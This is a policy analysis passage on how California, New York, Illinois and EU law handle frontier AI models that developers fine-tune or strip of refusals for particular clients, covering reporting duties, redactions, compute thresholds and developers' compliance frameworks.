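Whether a developer must report on a client version therefore depends largely on the rule the developer chooses. It could report on any version that gains more than five points on a biology test, which would include one with a nine-point gain like GPT-Rosalind-5.5's on laboratory troubleshooting. It could report on every version that refuses less, which would cover Claude Gov. Or it could report only when extra training uses more than a tenth of the computing power used to train the base model, which would exclude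 nearly every client version. A court might reject a rule that left the reporting duty with almost no effect, but the law sets no minimum standard.

The choice matters for a model like the first GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less. Such a model needs a transparency report if weaker refusals make a modification substantial, but it may not need one if only new capabilities count.

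By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "substantially modified".

A client would rarely become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model, because becoming one requires using enough computing power to train a frontier model. If the fine-tuning takes place on the original developer's servers, that developer might still have to produce a report when it makes the fine-tuned version available. If the client holds the weights and keeps the fine-tuned version to itself, probably nobody has to produce one.

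The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition could apply even to a modified model that needs no report. Anthropic's June 2025 claim about Claude Gov's safety testing came before the law, but a similar claim today could be unlawful if it misled people about catastrophic risk.

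### Redactions and federal contracts

A developer may redact a report required by California law to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This list doesn't include promises of confidentiality to a client, although Anthropic's own policy allows redactions for contractual obligations. The trade secrets that California protects are also the developer's, not the client's. A bank therefore couldn't prevent a required report by putting a secrecy clause in its contract. But the report wouldn't have to name the bank or describe its files, and "financial fraud investigation" might be enough to describe the intended use.

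The law exempts more risks when the client is a federal agency, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted this exemption in its analysis of the bill. A developer assessing an agency's model could therefore leave out harm from the agency's lawful operations, but not the risk that someone steals the model and uses it to make a weapon.

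SB 53 also doesn't apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If an agency's contract forbids Anthropic from disclosing that a version of Claude Gov exists, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a report on it. If the contract forbids only the release of test results, Anthropic might still have to publish the rest. The exception may not help an agency that buys the model through another company, such as a cloud provider, because that agency's contract isn't with the developer. The exception doesn't cover contracts with state agencies or foreign governments.

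### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, developers must report on substantially modified models. Large developers must also state how they decide whether a modification is substantial (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

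Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. That reading would exclude a bank that only connects a model to its files, but it doesn't directly address a bank that changes the model's weights.

New York could eventually define "substantial modification," which California has not done. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to carry out the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could, for example, specify that removing safeguards for a client is a substantial modification.

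Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The law includes the same duty to report on substantially modified models (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to have a framework or undergo audits until a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

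The annual audits could matter most for client versions. An independent auditor could ask for a list of every version a developer supplied and check why the developer treated some as minor. The law requires publication of audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so outsiders might learn that a developer applied its rule inconsistently without learning who its clients were.

### Europe: a client version is part of the same model

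The EU's AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers, the companies that supply these models, must test them and limit their risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treат a provider's later training as part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after the model goes on sale. A version of a flagship model that the provider fine-tunes for a client is therefore still the same model, and the provider's duty to keep assessing risks covers it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

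These rules can apply even to a provider with few customers, because the Commission's examples of placing a model on the EU market include copying it onto a customer's own computers.

Counting all the versions as one model can also give providers more time to comply. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's life. If OpenAI had GPT-4.1 on the EU market before 2 August 2025, a version that it fine-tuned for a client in 2026 would appear to have until 2 August 2027 too.

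Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, recognizes that versions of a model can differ in fine-tuning or safeguards. A risk assessment should generally cover all the versions that together create the model's systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A reduced-refusal version of a flagship model fits this description well, even if only one client uses it, but a bank's version of an older model probably doesn't.

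Developers that sign the code send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" that explanation. The code gives further post-training as an example of such a change. If the developer makes the change deliberately and plans to sell the result, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before the new version goes on the market.

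In the chemical manufacturer's case, the developer would have to assess the model's improved chemistry skills before handing it over. It could reuse parts of the earlier assessment that still applied, such as the cyber results. For the bank's fraud model, the developer might not need to update the assessment if the model still refused to help with weapons. The rule depends on someone noticing the problem, but the code also calls for lighter tests at set points, such as a particular stage of development or a change in who has access.

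The AI Office should learn more about client versions than the public does. A Model Report must describe the versions on sale or in use, including differences in their safeguards and risks. Developers publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, run its own tests on a model or order a recall. These powers would let the Commission investigate a client version that a company never announced.

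### Versions that are "similarly safe or safer"

The code requires less work from the developer of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For instance, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or give independent evaluators free access to the model. The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment. A model already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 can also be a reference model if the developer understands it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

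To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for serious harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible measurement error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It also must not differ in behaviour or safeguards in a way that could be expected to materially increase the risk. The developer must allow for uncertainty in these comparisons.

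A version trained on office letters should qualify if its refusals stay intact. A version that refuses fewer requests might fail to qualify even with identical benchmark scores, because its safeguards are weaker. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would be a harder case. Its nine-point gain in laboratory troubleshooting is more than negligible, but OpenAI could argue that the gain didn't materially increase the risk, since most of the other biology scores barely changed.

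These conditions are a better guide for client versions than asking generally whether a change is "significant", because they require the developer to compare capabilities, behaviour and safeguards separately. However, the developer makes these comparisons itself.

### When the client becomes responsible

A client that modifies a model can become its provider under EU law. The Commission considers this appropriate only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is the computing power used for the modification, with a threshold of a third of what went into the original model, the same as in Microsoft's policy.

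A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Suppose the original model has 200 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 6 × 10²⁴. The bank then trains the model on three passes through its 40,000 case files, which average 2,000 tokens each. The table compares the bank's training with larger projects.

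| Further training | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's case files | 240 million | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.0016% |
| The chemical manufacturer's records | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.07% |
| A very large specialist archive | 150 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1% |
| The one-third threshold | 5 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

The bank would need about 21,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. If the bank didn't know and couldn't estimate how much computing power went into the original model, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, still more than 11,000 times what the bank used. Reinforcement fine-tuning can use more computing power than the size of its dataset suggests, because the model generates many attempts at each task. A small project would still remain far below the threshold.

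The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that few modifications would currently meet the test, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only "in exceptional circumstances". The test spares thousands of businesses from rules meant for frontier developers, but the manufacturer's training could add dangerous chemistry skills with less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train the original model. Because the test is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle consider the change in risk instead, although the FAQ presents the one-third figure as decisive.

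A client that does pass the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models.

Who counts as the modifier matters even below the threshold. The European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor when a client fine-tunes a model through an API. If the bank chooses the data but the developer keeps the weights, the Commission could treat the training as the developer's own, and the developer would then have to keep assessing the version as part of its model. If the bank holds the weights, it is more likely to count as the modifier and, below the threshold, would have none of a provider's duties. The code still requires the original developer to have safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

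### Defence and use outside Europe

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry's customized system could qualify, unless the ministry also used it for ordinary office work. The exclusion applies to AI systems, the products built around a model, so a developer that sold the same model to other customers in the EU would keep its duties for that model.

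EU rules probably don't apply to Claude Gov, because US agencies use it on American classified networks and Anthropic doesn't appear to supply it on the EU market. The general models it is built from can still come under those rules when Anthropic sells them in Europe.

Under the code, a developer may redact a Model Report sent to the AI Office only where national security laws that apply to the developer require it. American secrecy laws could therefore keep details of an agency's version from the AI Office. A private client's confidentiality clause would not be grounds for redaction, although the details might never reach the public.

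### How OpenAI and Anthropic apply the rules

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the framework California requires and as a public summary of the one it follows under the EU code. The document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a model customized for a client could pose a risk it covers even if the model couldn't cause harm on the much larger scale that the Preparedness Framework addresses.

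For models under the EU rules, OpenAI promises to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One of its examples, a material change in capabilities "through further post-training", clearly could apply to a client version. But OpenAI doesn't repeat the code's requirement to finish the assessment before selling the changed model.

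Some of OpenAI's wording is also looser than the code's. The code requires signatories to conduct lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" conduct them. For its most capable models, the code allows a developer to skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and means of acting haven't changed. OpenAI would skip one if capabilities "have not materially changed", a condition that leaves out behaviour. It might therefore skip the update for a model that had only become less likely to refuse requests.

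These differences don't release OpenAI from its commitments under the code, since the framework is only a summary. They matter more in California, where a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. OpenAI lists the release of an updated model as a possible reason for lighter tests. But it doesn't say when a model counts as "substantially modified" and therefore needs a California transparency report, so it's hard to predict which client versions will get one.

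Under California law, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework must explain when the company considers a model substantially modified. The framework must also cover cyberattacks a model carries out without human oversight, although the Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate cyber threshold. A version of Claude could therefore need a transparency report even if Anthropic didn't consider it "publicly deployed" and left it out of its Risk Reports.

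### Proposals for models that clients modify

Laws aimed at the original developer may not cover risks that others add later. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines this gap in the EU and Britain. The paper uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, so its proposals concern clients that do their own training more than versions customized by the original developer, such as Claude Gov.

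Compute can be a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. In research on improvements made after initial training, most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A client would need more than 33 times as much training as in a typical fine-tuning run to reach the EU's threshold, assuming cost is proportional to compute.

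One remedy is to regulate the clients. Williams and colleagues would do this only if a client's changes raise risk to an unacceptable level and new duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. Lawmakers could use a precise test, such as an amount of computing power, or a general one, such as whether the client has reason to believe its changes are dangerous. The general test would be more likely to cover the chemical manufacturer, but a company might not know whether the test applied to it. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of test.

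The main objection to strict rules for companies that modify models is that these companies are numerous and varied. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Many had no reason to modify a model in a dangerous way, and strict rules could discourage useful work. Clients may also know too little about the original model to assess it. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of a downstream modification causing concrete harm, although such a link is hard to prove.

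Another remedy is to make the original developer responsible for preventing dangerous modifications, for example by restricting what clients can change. This works well when the training happens on the developer's servers, where the developer can screen the data and test the result. It works less well once a client has the weights, and no developer can foresee every modification. Governments could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify who is liable for harm under existing law. Either option would burden businesses less but might not stop a careless or malicious client.

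Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary and think rules for some clients may also be warranted. Control of the weights would be a sensible basis for dividing the work on client versions. The company that holds the weights can test the finished model, while the original developer can supply the base model's test results and warn which kinds of training would make those results unreliable.
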